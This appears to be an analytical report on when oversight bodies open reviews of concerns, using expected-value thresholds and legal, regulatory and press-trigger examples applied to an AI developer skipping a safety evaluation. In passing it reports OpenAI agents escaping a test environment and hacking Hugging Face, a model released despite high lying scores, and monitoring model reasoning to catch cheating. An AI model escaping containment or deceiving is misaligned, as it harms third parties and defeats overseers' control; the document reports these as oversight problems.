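An urgent concern can be any of three things:

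- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy;
- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from it, on a material fact about an intelligence activity;
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, against an employee who reported an urgent concern.

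The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress with any comments. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days of taking it. The employee can't challenge any of this in court, but if the inspector general doesn't find her complaint credible, she may go to the committees herself, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

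"Appears credible" sounds like an easier test than "substantial likelihood", and the duty it creates is also lighter. The complaint has to reach people outside the agency who can ask questions, but nobody has to investigate it. It makes sense to require less evidence for forwarding a complaint than for ordering an inquiry, since a mistaken complaint only takes a committee some time to read.

The 14 days used to run from the day the inspector general received the complaint. Since an amendment in December 2024, they have run from the day the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress. An employee who doesn't know she has to confirm this could wait indefinitely, as might an Anthropic employee who raised a concern in an informal conversation that nobody filed.

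Congress also had to settle who decides whether a complaint is urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains that the Department of Justice disputed an inspector general's view that a 2019 complaint met the definition, and that a 2022 law then gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide. This matters because a threshold does little good if the organisation under suspicion can reinterpret it after the complaint arrives.

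A parallel procedure in section 416 of the U.S. Code covers conflicts of interest. If an agency head decides that a complaint gives him a conflict, he returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence instead. The weakness is that the agency head makes that decision himself.

None of this limits what the intelligence community's inspector general may investigate on her own judgment. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, lets her take complaints from "any person". She must also report to the Director immediately when she learns of a particularly serious or flagrant problem, whether or not anyone has complained.

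### What the threshold should depend on

The legal tests all use words such as "possible", "credible" and "substantial", and none of them says how likely the allegation has to be. A simple calculation gives a starting point. Opening a review pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the allegation is true, *L* is the loss to expect if it is true and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that loss that a review would avert, and *c* is the cost of the review. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the lowest probability at which a review is worth opening:

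*p\** = *c* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a full review costs $100,000, a serious breach causes an average loss of $4 million, and a review prevents half of that loss. If the allegation is true, the review saves an average of $2 million. A review is therefore worth opening when the allegation has more than a 5% chance of being true, even if it is probably false.

The cost should include the investigators' pay, the time staff spend answering questions, possible release delays, and the weeks that people who did nothing wrong spend under suspicion. The share of harm averted, *r*, depends heavily on speed. In 2026 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, examined five investigations by the CIGIE committee that handles allegations against inspectors general. The law gives that committee 150 days, but the five investigations took between 427 and 1,246 days. If an AI developer took that long to investigate a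 skipped evaluation, it might have retired the model before the investigation ended, and *r* would be close to zero.

Suppose that staff at an AI developer raise 200 concerns a year and that 5% of them, or ten, are serious. These numbers are invented, but 5% isn't unreasonable. OSC also handles complaints of retaliation and other prohibited treatment of employees, and just under 5% of those it closed in 2025 ended in the employee's favour.

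Reviewing all 200 concerns would cost $20 million and avert $20 million of losses, so the company would do no better than if it ignored them all. It therefore hires someone to read each concern first, at $1,000 per concern. This screening catches eight of the ten serious concerns (80%) and lets through 19 of the other 190 (10%). The company opens 27 reviews, eight of which find something serious, and closes the other two serious concerns without a review.

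About 30% of the concerns that passed the sift are serious, compared with 1.2% of the 173 that didn't. The break-even point of 5% lies between these rates, so the sift's threshold is reasonable. Reviewing the 173 closed concerns as well would cost $17.3 million and avert $4 million in harm.

This depends on the size of the loss. If a serious breach cost $40 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.5%. The same sift, run just as carefully, would then be too strict, because even the allegations it closed would be worth reviewing in full. A company can't sensibly use one credibility threshold for both expense claims and tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

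### A cheap first inquiry

So far the company can only open a full review or do nothing. Most real offices can also take a smaller step, such as making a few phone calls or requesting a file.

Suppose that a preliminary inquiry costs $5,000 and clears three-quarters of the unfounded concerns, but also wrongly clears one serious concern in ten. The company can then use a looser first sift, which passes all ten serious concerns and 40% of the rest. That sends 86 concerns to a preliminary inquiry, and 28 of them go on to a full review.

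| | Full reviews | Serious concerns caught | Total cost | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 10 | $20.0m | $20m | $0 |
| Strict sift | 27 | 8 | $2.9m | $16m | $13.1m |
| Loose sift, then inquiry | 28 | 9 | $3.4m | $18m | $14.6m |

The company catches one more serious concern for about $530,000 extra, and catching it averts $2 million.

The inquiry also means the company needs two thresholds for how credible an allegation must be, one for making an inquiry and a higher one for starting a full review at once. On these figures, an inquiry is worth making when the chance that a concern is serious is above about 1.7%, whereas the threshold would be 5% if a full review were the only option. Above about 26%, the company should skip the inquiry, because the risk of wrongly clearing a serious case outweighs the money saved.

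Section 1214, which covers retaliation complaints, requires OSC to investigate every allegation of a prohibited personnel practice, but only "to the extent necessary" to determine whether there are reasonable grounds to believe it. The depth of investigation therefore varies. In 2025, OSC received 6,572 of these complaints and spent an average of $3,078 on each one it resolved, which could not have paid for a full investigation of every complaint.

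### Where the formula fails

The formula requires a value for *p*, which a company that has never tracked its complaints doesn't have. Keeping records only partly solves this. OSC can count the allegations that passed its test and turned out to be unfounded, but it can't count the true ones it closed, because nobody investigated them. A reviewer who sees only her false alarms will tend to conclude that she is too lenient.

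One remedy is to reopen a random sample of closed concerns. But in the example with the strict sift, only two of the 173 closed concerns are serious. A sample of 20 would have only a 22% chance of including at least one of them, so finding none would prove little. The company would have to repeat the sampling for years or draw much larger samples, which is practical only if each check takes little work.

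Very large losses cause a different problem. If the possible loss is $100 billion and a $100,000 review would avert half of it, the break-even probability is two in a million. Nobody can tell an allegation with a two-in-a-million chance of being true from one with a one-in-a-million chance. Every concern that mentions a catastrophe would therefore pass, including the confused and malicious ones, and anyone who wanted to tie up the investigators could do it by mentioning one. Each review would still be worth its cost under the formula, but a team with time for 30 reviews a year has to rank the concerns.

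The statutes offer a partial answer, because some of their filters don't depend on probability. Section 1213 requires a danger to be "specific" as well as substantial, and the definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion on policy. An AI developer could likewise require a claim that someone can check, such as one that names a model and a test, before it considers how bad the consequences might be. "This lab will kill us all" may be a reasonable worry, but it gives an investigator little to check.

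Under the formula, an office also judges each allegation on its own. But three vague reports about one team may mean more together than any one does alone. CIGIE recommends information systems that help offices spot such patterns, which an office can't do if it deletes weak complaints.

### The skipped evaluation under these tests

Suppose the engineer's company adopted these rules, with the head of internal audit as inspector general, the chief executive as agency head and the board committee in place of Congress. On the day she speaks to her manager, the engineer also writes to the head of internal audit. She names the model, gives the date her colleagues started using it, and says she looked for an evaluation record and couldn't find one.

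Under the Inspector General Act's test, the head of internal audit may open an investigation that afternoon, and could do so even if the engineer had only heard a rumour. She could also decline because her team is busy, as long as she records that reason.

Under OSC's test, the engineer's first-hand account probably shows a substantial likelihood that somebody broke a rule, if the safety framework counts as a rule, but the lunch rumour probably doesn't. The decision could take 45 days, though, and the chief executive's report another 60, while the newspaper story appears on day 21. The chief executive would also be investigating his own company.

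The urgent-concern procedure is faster. If the engineer confirms on the first day that she wants the board committee to know, the 14-day and seven-day periods end on day 21, so the committee would hear from its own staff by the day of the story at the latest. But one skipped evaluation of a model that may be harmless might not meet the definition's "serious or flagrant" test. Her case would be much stronger if an executive had told the board that the evaluation was complete, because a false statement on a material fact qualifies separately.

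The formula requires a guess at the loss. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the untested model causes a billion dollars of damage, an expected loss of $1 million, and that a review would avert half of it. A full investigation that costs $100,000 is then worth opening if the engineer is more than 20% likely to be right. She works there, has looked for the record and has named the model, so her allegation surely passes that threshold, though the lunch rumour may not.

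But nobody has to start with a full investigation. Spending an afternoon looking for the evaluation might cost $500. If that check is reliable, it is worth making whenever the chance that the claim is true is better than about one in 800, and even the rumour meets that threshold. If the evaluation is found and has the right date on it, no further investigation is needed. If it isn't found, the claim is very likely true, and there is a strong case for a full investigation.

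Anyone who had glanced at the mine agency's list would have seen the Pacific mines marked "abandoned" and concluded that no inspection was due. The person checking the engineer's claim should therefore ask for the test output, since a box marked "complete" or "not required" might be part of the problem. This takes a little longer, but it is still little enough work that a company could promise to do it for every report of a missing evaluation, with no credibility threshold, and save the harder judgment for the investigations that follow.

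## Press reports and reviews opened without a complaint

A promise to check every report of a missing evaluation only works if somebody makes a report. In the engineer's case, nobody does. A journalist is the next person to describe the skipped evaluation, but journalists have no standing under the company's policy.

A press trigger is a rule or practice under which published reporting can start a review without a complaint. An own-initiative review is one that the reviewing body decides to open without a complaint or request. The two often go together, since a body that can open its own reviews will get some of its ideas from press reports. But a head of internal audit might open a review because of a pattern in her own records, and a regulator might have to log every relevant news story without being free to look for problems on its own.

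If one of the engineer's colleagues reads the story and files a report, the ordinary complaint rule applies. At Anthropic, a report with only the article attached should be enough to require an investigation. But somebody has to file it, and everyone at the company may read the story and assume that someone else will deal with it.

### Two watchdogs at the World Bank Group

The World Bank Group has two bodies that check whether it followed its own environmental and social policies. They are a useful comparison because a reviewer of a safety framework would also check whether an institution kept its published promises. The Inspection Panel covers the World Bank's loans to governments. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) covers the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies, and a sister agency that insures investments.

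The Panel normally needs a request from people whom a project affects. Under the resolution that the World Bank (2025) adopted in March of that year, a request has to meet these conditions:

- It comes from at least two people with a common concern in the borrowing country, or from their representative.
- They assert that the Bank seriously violated its policies and that this has harmed them, or is likely to.
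- They have already raised the matter with the Bank's management and consider the response inadequate.
- The matter isn't about procurement, the loan didn't close too long ago (15 months for newer projects), and the Panel hasn't already dealt with the matter, unless there is new evidence.

Management then has 21 business days to respond, and the Panel has another 21 to decide whether the request is eligible and recommend for or against an investigation. The Bank's executive directors authorise investigations, but if the Panel recommends one, they may discuss only the technical conditions and can't turn it down on the merits.

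Neither a journalist nor a villager acting alone can make such a request. A news story can lead to an investigation only through the directors. Any director may ask for an investigation in special cases of serious alleged violations, and the full board may order one at any time.

CAO is easier to approach. Under the policy of CAO (2021), one person who believes a project has harmed or may harm her can write in any language, and missing information doesn't block the complaint. CAO has 15 business days to screen the complaint, with up to 20 more if it needs clarification. It checks whether the project is active, whether the complaint concerns environmental or social effects, and whether the complainant is among the people affected. It turns away frivolous and malicious complaints. CAO then has up to 90 business days for an assessment, during which the complainant and the company can choose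 mediation. If they don't, CAO has 45 business days to decide, in an "appraisal", whether to investigate. Reaching that decision can take 150 business days, or about seven months, even without extensions.

CAO can also begin an appraisal with no complaint at all, if its director general, the World Bank Group's president, the board or management asks for one in writing. The request must rest on one of three grounds:

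1. The compliance issues are of systemic importance.
2. There are concerns about particularly severe harm.
3. The people affected may face reprisals, or fear them, and so can't complain.

CAO then applies the same appraisal test as for a complaint. It looks for preliminary signs of harm, preliminary signs that IFC broke its policies, and a plausible link between them. The director general decides whether to investigate, and CAO confirmed in a self-assessment for 2024 that this doesn't need the board's approval. Management can ask the board to review a decision to investigate, but only on technical points, and the decision normally stands if the board doesn't act within ten business days.

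*Discussion with the IFC/MIGA Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO)* (Bretton Woods Project, 2014), which contains notes of a meeting with CAO that year, describes this power to start cases internally as unusual. Strictly, only the director general's own requests lead to own-initiative reviews, since the other requests come from outside CAO. Press coverage isn't one of the grounds for a review, so someone who has read an alarming article must explain which ground it supports. This is a sensible filter, because the fact that a newspaper reported something is not a reason to think that harm is severe.

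A case from Honduras shows how a complaint-only rule can delay a review. IFC had agreed to lend $30 million to Corporación Dinant, a palm oil company in the Aguán valley, where dozens of people died in a conflict over land. Activists publicly accused the company's guards of some of the killings, which the company denied. In April 2012 the head of CAO opened an appraisal on her own authority. The resulting audit, published in January 2014, found that IFC staff had underestimated the risks of violence and land conflict and hadn't checked them adequately, even though critics had raised them publicly. Local groups filed their own complaints in 2014. If CAO had had to wait for those complaints, it would have started about two years later, and perhaps later still, since the audit may have encouraged people to come forward.

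### The European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, has a broader power than CAO, with no list of permitted grounds. Under Article 228 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Ombudsman conducts inquiries "for which he finds grounds", either on a complaint or on his or her own initiative. The main limit is that the Ombudsman can't inquire into facts that are or have been before a court.

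Complaints face more conditions. The complainant must be an EU citizen or live or have a registered office in the EU, must have contacted the institution concerned first, and must complain within two years of learning the facts. The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected.

In June 2023 the *Adriana*, a fishing boat carrying migrants, sank off Greece and several hundred people died. In July, after weeks of news coverage, the Ombudsman opened an own-initiative inquiry into the role of Frontex, the EU's border agency. The Ombudsman concluded in February 2024 that Frontex had followed its rules, but that those rules left it too dependent on national authorities. Frontex had offered help four times and the Greek authorities hadn't replied. A campaign group could have complained instead, so a complaint-only rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented this inquiry. But the group would first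 have had to approach Frontex, and the inquiry might have been limited to what the group thought to ask.

The weakness of such a discretionary power is that nobody can make the Ombudsman use it. A rule that requires action on press reports has to be more specific, and two American safety regulators have written such rules.

### How OSHA sorts a news story

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces. Its *Field Operations Manual* classifies media reports as "referrals", along with tips from other government agencies and observations by OSHA's own inspectors. This applies whether OSHA staff read the story or a reporter calls them.

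The local office first asks whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a violation or hazard exists. If not, it records why and does nothing further. If so, it compares the information with a list of criteria for an on-site inspection. Most of the criteria apply whatever the source, but a current employee who signs a complaint gets some extra rights.

| Source | What normally justifies an inspection | If OSHA decides not to act |
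|---|---|---|
| Signed complaint from a current employee or a representative | Reasonable grounds to believe that a violation exposes workers to physical harm | Written reasons and a right to have the decision reviewed |
| Any other complaint | A potentially *serious* hazard, or another criterion such as the employer's record of violations | Notice if possible |
| News story or other referral | The same as for any other complaint | Notice if possible |

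OSHA normally starts an inspection within five working days when a formal complaint alleges a serious hazard. Other inspections begin as soon as resources permit.

A story that doesn't justify an inspection can still lead to an "inquiry". OSHA tells the employer what the story alleges and asks for an answer within five working days, with supporting documents such as measurements or photographs. It also encourages the employer to post OSHA's letter where all employees can read it. If the employer doesn't answer, or gives an inadequate answer, OSHA schedules an inspection.

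This takes little effort and suits a story that may be wrong, but it relies on the employer to describe its own conduct. When OSHA is following up on a complaint, it passes the employer's answer to the complainant, who can dispute it. With a news story, there may be nobody to dispute the answer, because the reporter may not know enough and her source may not want to be found. The posted letter helps a little, since a worker who sees it can contact OSHA.

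Congress has exempted some employers, such as some small businesses in low-hazard industries, from most inspections. For these employers, the information must come from a current employee or her representative, so a news story alone isn't enough.

### How the nuclear regulator sorts one

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a wider range of concerns. Its directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), defines an allegation as any unproven assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities NRC regulates. Staff may recognise one on television, in a newspaper or on social media, and the person who made the public statement then counts as the "alleger" even if she never contacted the agency. There is "no threshold" for accepting a concern that fits the definition. Hawkins (2025), in *Meeting of Organization of Agreement States (OAS)*, told state regulators that the concern needn't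 even describe a potential violation.

An employee who comes across such a story should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days. A review board of at least three people, including a senior manager, normally meets within 30 days of the agency's receiving the allegation. The board judges how much the concern matters for safety and assigns the work:

- If there may be an immediate or significant threat to the public, staff act at once and the board meets as soon as possible. The NRC normally asks the plant operator to respond straight away.
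- If the concern is technical, NRC staff may inspect, review documents or ask the operator for a written evaluation.
- If someone may have broken a requirement deliberately or through careless disregard, the board discusses an investigation with the NRC's Office of Investigations.
- If the matter belongs to another agency, the NRC refers it there.

For simpler concerns, the NRC aims to finish within six months.

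The NRC's definition of an allegation excludes some news stories. A third party's claim of retaliation doesn't qualify, so an article about a plant that punished a worker wouldn't count unless the worker came forward. The definition also excludes problems the operator has already logged for correction, unless somebody asserts that the operator is handling them badly. The agency therefore doesn't reopen a logged problem merely because a newspaper has discovered it.

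Asking the operator to evaluate an allegation is the most disputed step. In 2009 the watchdog group POGO objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to operators and wanted the NRC to refer as few as it could. The current directive still favours asking the operator, on the grounds that the operator has the staff, equipment and documents at hand. But except in urgent cases, the NRC generally won't ask if doing so could expose the source or compromise an investigation, or if the allegation is against the senior managers who would receive the request.

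The NRC accepts almost anything and then limits the effort it spends, whereas OSHA dismisses a story at the outset if it finds no reasonable grounds. The NRC's approach loses fewer weakly supported but true allegations, but it is slower, because staff generally may not check whether an allegation is valid until the board has met, unless the matter is urgent. Waiting protects sources and investigations from clumsy first calls, though it could add a month's delay to a check that takes an afternoon.

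### An inspector general follows a magazine story

Inspectors general need no complaint to open a review, so they can act on a press report the day it appears. On 24 March 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that a senior White House official had added its editor to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described air strikes in Yemen before they took place. Two days later the magazine published the messages, and the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department's acting inspector general to investigate. He announced a review on 3 April, ten days after the first story.

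The public report, released on 4 December 2025, found that Hegseth had sent strike times over an unapproved network a few hours before the strikes. This broke department policy and could have endangered pilots and the mission. Hegseth declined an interview and gave a written statement. Because some messages had been automatically deleted, the investigators relied on the copy *The Atlantic* had published.

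Formally, this review began with a request that followed news coverage, since the inspector general cited the senators' letter. He had the power to begin without it, but a letter from both parties protected him politically when he was reviewing the head of his own department. Either way, the review depended on the magazine's article, because nobody in the chat was likely to file a complaint and the senators would have had nothing to ask about without it.

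### Does the argument for press triggers hold up?

Supporters of press triggers think a news report should be able to start a review. They argue, roughly, that reporters hear from people who distrust internal channels, that reputable outlets check what they print, and that an organisation can't defend ignoring what everyone else has read.

The claim about distrustful insiders has some support. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, writes that nuclear workers sometimes take concerns to the media or campaign groups to protect their identities and jobs. CAO's reprisal ground rests on a similar idea, that people may not complain because they are afraid. Neither source shows how many such people reporters reach. An AI researcher who doesn't trust her compliance team may trust a journalist even less, particularly if she has signed a confidentiality agreement. But a press trigger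 is useful if reporters reach even some people whom the formal channel misses, which seems safe to assume.

How much publication adds to an allegation's credibility depends on the outlet. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 tips about skipped safety tests, and 20 are true. Its checks let through 60% of the true tips and 10% of the false ones, so it prints 12 true stories and 8 false ones. An allegation it prints therefore has a 60% chance of being true, up from 20% for an unchecked tip. These figures are invented, but any outlet that rejects a larger share of false tips than of true ones will raise the chance to some degree. A social media account that posts every tip leaves the chance at 20%. If ten other outlets repeat the newspaper's story without doing their own reporting, the chance is still 60%, though a director who gets many calls about the story may think it is much higher.

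Even a good newspaper checks different things from an investigator. Its reporter can establish that two employees independently say there was no evaluation, but she usually can't search the company's records to see whether another team ran one. The premise is therefore strong enough to justify a records check, and sometimes a full investigation, but too weak to settle the facts. The NRC's rule doesn't depend on this premise, because the agency accepts allegations from social media and assesses their credibility later.

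The claim that ignoring public information is indefensible is the most persuasive of the three, but it justifies only a duty to make a first check and record a decision, not a duty to investigate whatever appears in print. In the Dinant case, critics had already raised the risks in public, so IFC could hardly plead ignorance of them, and failing to look would have been indefensible. But an organisation hasn't ignored a story if it reads it, checks the central claim, finds the missing record and writes down its reasons for stopping.

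### The objections

Reporters choose stories for their newsworthiness, which is a poor guide to danger. A quarrel between two famous executives will get more attention than a badly designed test for biological risks, and a small developer may get none. A review team that followed the headlines would neglect the dull problems. The best protection is to use press reports to add items to the review list but not to decide their order. The NRC's board ranks concerns by their importance for safety, and OSHA applies the same inspection criteria to a front-page story as to an anonymous phone call. Neither rule helps a review team find problems that no reporter covers, which is a good reason to keep scheduled audits as well.

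Opening reviews in response to press reports may also reward leaks. If a newspaper story gets an answer within a week while an internal report sits for two months, employees will conclude that leaking works better. Leaks from an AI developer can do harm, since attackers may learn where to look from an article about a weak safeguard. But this problem comes mostly from the slowness of the internal channel. OSHA gives the person who signs a complaint more than it gives the newspaper, including written reasons and a right of review. An AI developer could similarly promise to check an employee's report at least as quickly as a press report of the same problem.

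The opposite risk is that the company investigates the leak instead of the evaluation, as OpenAI's misconduct rules would allow. Rules that let a press report start a safety review need to require different investigators for the review and for any leak inquiry. Otherwise, staff will reasonably see the review as a way to catch whoever spoke to the press.

Some critics suspect that reviews that follow bad publicity are meant to protect reputations. A company can announce an "independent review", decline to comment while it continues, and hope that people lose interest before it ends. The World Bank and the NRC both limit this use of reviews. The Inspection Panel and the Bank's management should decline media contacts while an investigation is pending or under way, and the NRC normally neither confirms nor denies that an inspection follows from an allegation. The NRC considers publishing its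 assessment to maintain confidence only on very rare occasions, such as when someone has raised a concern very publicly. In a company, however, secrecy makes it easier to bury an unwelcome finding, so it would be better to say little when the review opens and commit in advance to telling the board the result.

The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers often can't verify what an article says. The reporter won't name the sources, and the quotations may leave out the model, the date or the test. NRC staff ordinarily ask the alleger for more detail, but they can't if only the reporter knows who the alleger is. They also refuse "off the record" information, so the reporter can't privately tell them what the article left out. NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) has separate guidance for allegations in the media and for vague allegations, and many allegations will fit both descriptions.

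This objection is strong against vague stories such as "staff fear that safety is slipping", but weak when an article claims that nobody took a specific required step, because the reviewer can look for a record of that step without knowing who the source was. In the Signal case, the published messages were the best evidence available.

### The morning the newspaper story appears

Suppose it is day 21, and the story names the model and quotes two unnamed employees who say their colleagues were using it before anyone had run the required evaluation.

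Under a rule like the Inspection Panel's, the story would not start a review by itself. Nobody has been harmed yet, the two employees aren't the people the model might hurt, and a request would have to come from people who had already complained to management. A single director could still ask for an investigation if she thought the breach was serious enough.

A rule like CAO's would let the head of internal audit open an appraisal herself. Her natural reason for doing so would be the fear of reprisals, since the sources wouldn't give their names. She would have to put her reasons in writing and then look for signs of a breach, of potential harm and of a link between the two. The 45-day limit wouldn't help much, because CAO counts it from the transfer of a complaint, and here there is no complaint.

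Under the NRC's rule, any employee of the review body who reads the article should forward it by day 26, and a board should meet by day 51. If the article accused the company's executives personally, the board would probably not ask them for an explanation. But nobody would normally look for the evaluation before the board met, which seems too slow when staff are already using the model.

OSHA's inquiry fits the case best. The story gives reasonable grounds to suspect a violation but may not show a serious hazard, so the reviewer would ask the team about the allegation that afternoon and request the evaluation record within five working days, by day 28. If the team produced test output from before its staff got access, the review could end. If it produced nothing, or only a form marked "complete", a full investigation would follow.

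An AI developer could adopt this without giving journalists a formal role. It would only have to require its compliance team to log any published claim that a named safety step didn't happen, as if an employee had reported it. The head of internal audit, not the engineer's manager, should then handle the request for records. She should also ask who had heard about the missing evaluation before the newspaper did, because the article may not mention the manager's failure to speak up.

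## How concerns raised outside formal channels reach a review body

Two employees told the newspaper about the skipped evaluation, and neither filed a report. Other people who worry about an AI developer's safety practices often don't file one either. They tell a manager, write to the directors, resign in public, sue, or talk to a journalist, an advocacy group or an outside evaluator. Their concern may still reach someone who can open a review, but usually only if someone along the way chooses to pass it on.

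| Route | Who must pass the concern on | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Remark to a manager | The manager, at companies such as OpenAI that expect managers to escalate issues | With a manager who disagrees, forgets or is at fault |
| A leader files for the employee | Nobody; at Anthropic the leader may choose to file | With a leader who never gets round to it |
| Letter to directors | Nobody, unless company policy makes the director a recipient of reports | With whoever opens the letter |
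| Resignation statement | Nobody | With readers who have no power to review anything |
| Lawsuit | Nobody; the company only has to answer the legal claims | At a settlement or dismissal |
| Journalist | Nobody | With an editor who doesn't publish, or with the readers |
| Advocacy group's complaint to an attorney general | Nobody; the attorney general decides whether to act | In the attorney general's office, often without public notice |
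| Outside evaluator | Depends on the evaluator's contract | At a confidentiality clause |

### A manager who disagrees

A manager who thinks a concern is wrong or unimportant can stop it from going further without concealing anything. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that this happened to him.

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon took a leading position. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination by its chatbot, Grok, to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Elon Musk, the company's founder, expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly refused to put it in place. Kim arranged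 to present his concerns to the company's leaders in September 2025, but he says Ba fired him just before he could.

If Kim is right, his concern stopped one level below the people who could have ordered a review, and he used the presentation to get around that obstacle. Musk may have heard about some of it anyway. Kim also alleges, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit that European rules required for a new coding model, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when these reports appeared.

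Outsiders had noticed a different problem with what seems to be the same model. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, notes that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Anyone could compare the published score with the published limit, but only an insider could have known about the misrepresentation Kim alleges.

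Kim's lawsuit probably won't determine whether xAI tested Grok properly. He wants damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower law. To win, he has to show, roughly, that he reasonably believed he was reporting unlawful conduct and that his complaints contributed to his dismissal. He could prove both even if Grok was safe. His lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which might reveal more than many internal reviews would. But the two sides could settle early and keep the documents private.

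xAI hasn't announced a review of the concerns themselves. It may have carried one out without telling anybody.

### A letter to the board

An employee whose manager won't pass on her concern can write to the directors. At Anthropic, her letter might count as a formal report, because at least one director must be authorized to receive such reports. At OpenAI, a letter sent straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee bypasses the compliance team. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, allows shareholders to sue directors who knowingly disregard serious signs of lawbreaking, so directors can't safely ignore every letter. Such suits rarely succeed, and they usually involve something very different from a missed evaluation.

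Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the company's board and several of its safety bodies on 8 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had allowed METR to examine its records.

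According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the letter urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. The researchers also feared that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it dismissed them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was her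 access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work, and the IT department hadn't removed it afterwards.

OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The full statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the alleged breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

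OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was completing contracts with outside assessors. In November it announced four assessors, including METR, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to drop METR hasn't come true. It isn't clear that the letter made a difference, because the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators more access on 12 September, before the dismissals.

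### When the dispute is about the employee

Korbak says he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, which is one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. Researchers can test this ability, for instance by giving a model a task that tempts it to cheat and checking whether its written reasoning reveals the cheating. OpenAI pointed to its published work on the subject, and the Safety and Security Committee may have looked into the warning. But the only investigation OpenAI described in its reply was the one into the three researchers.

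Journalists can write about a dismissal and lawyers can argue over it because it has a date, named people and two conflicting accounts. A worry about monitoring has none of these, and most readers can't judge it. OpenAI's policy adds to this imbalance by reserving formal investigations for misconduct.

Whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers fairly is a separate question from whether their concern about monitoring was correct. The researchers may have broken the rules and still be right about monitoring, or OpenAI may have dismissed them unfairly over a mistaken concern. A board that wanted to answer both questions could give the safety concern to a reviewer who has no role in the employment dispute and doesn't need to know whether the researchers behaved well.

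Employees may find it hard to bring concerns even to a review that the board ordered. After OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023 and staff forced his return, an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. An employee with relevant information about Altman would therefore have had to identify herself while he was again running the company.

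### Resignation statements and exit agreements

Employees who leave a developer can speak more freely, unless they have signed an agreement that prevents it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, said he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and had given up equity to be able to criticise it.

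No one was required to act on either statement. OpenAI closed Leike's team that week and moved its members to other groups. At the end of the month, its board set up the Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to examine the company's safety processes over 90 days. The resignations may have prompted this, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model, which gave it another reason to review its safeguards.

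Kokotajlo's equity drew attention to the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Staff who didn't cooperate risked losing stock options. Altman withdrew the threat and said that he hadn't known about it and was "very sorry". By then the agreements had probably silenced some people, and no review body could have known what those people would have said.

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, about half of them anonymously. They wanted AI companies to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. As Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports, they also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". OpenAI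 replied that it was proud of its safety record, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee.

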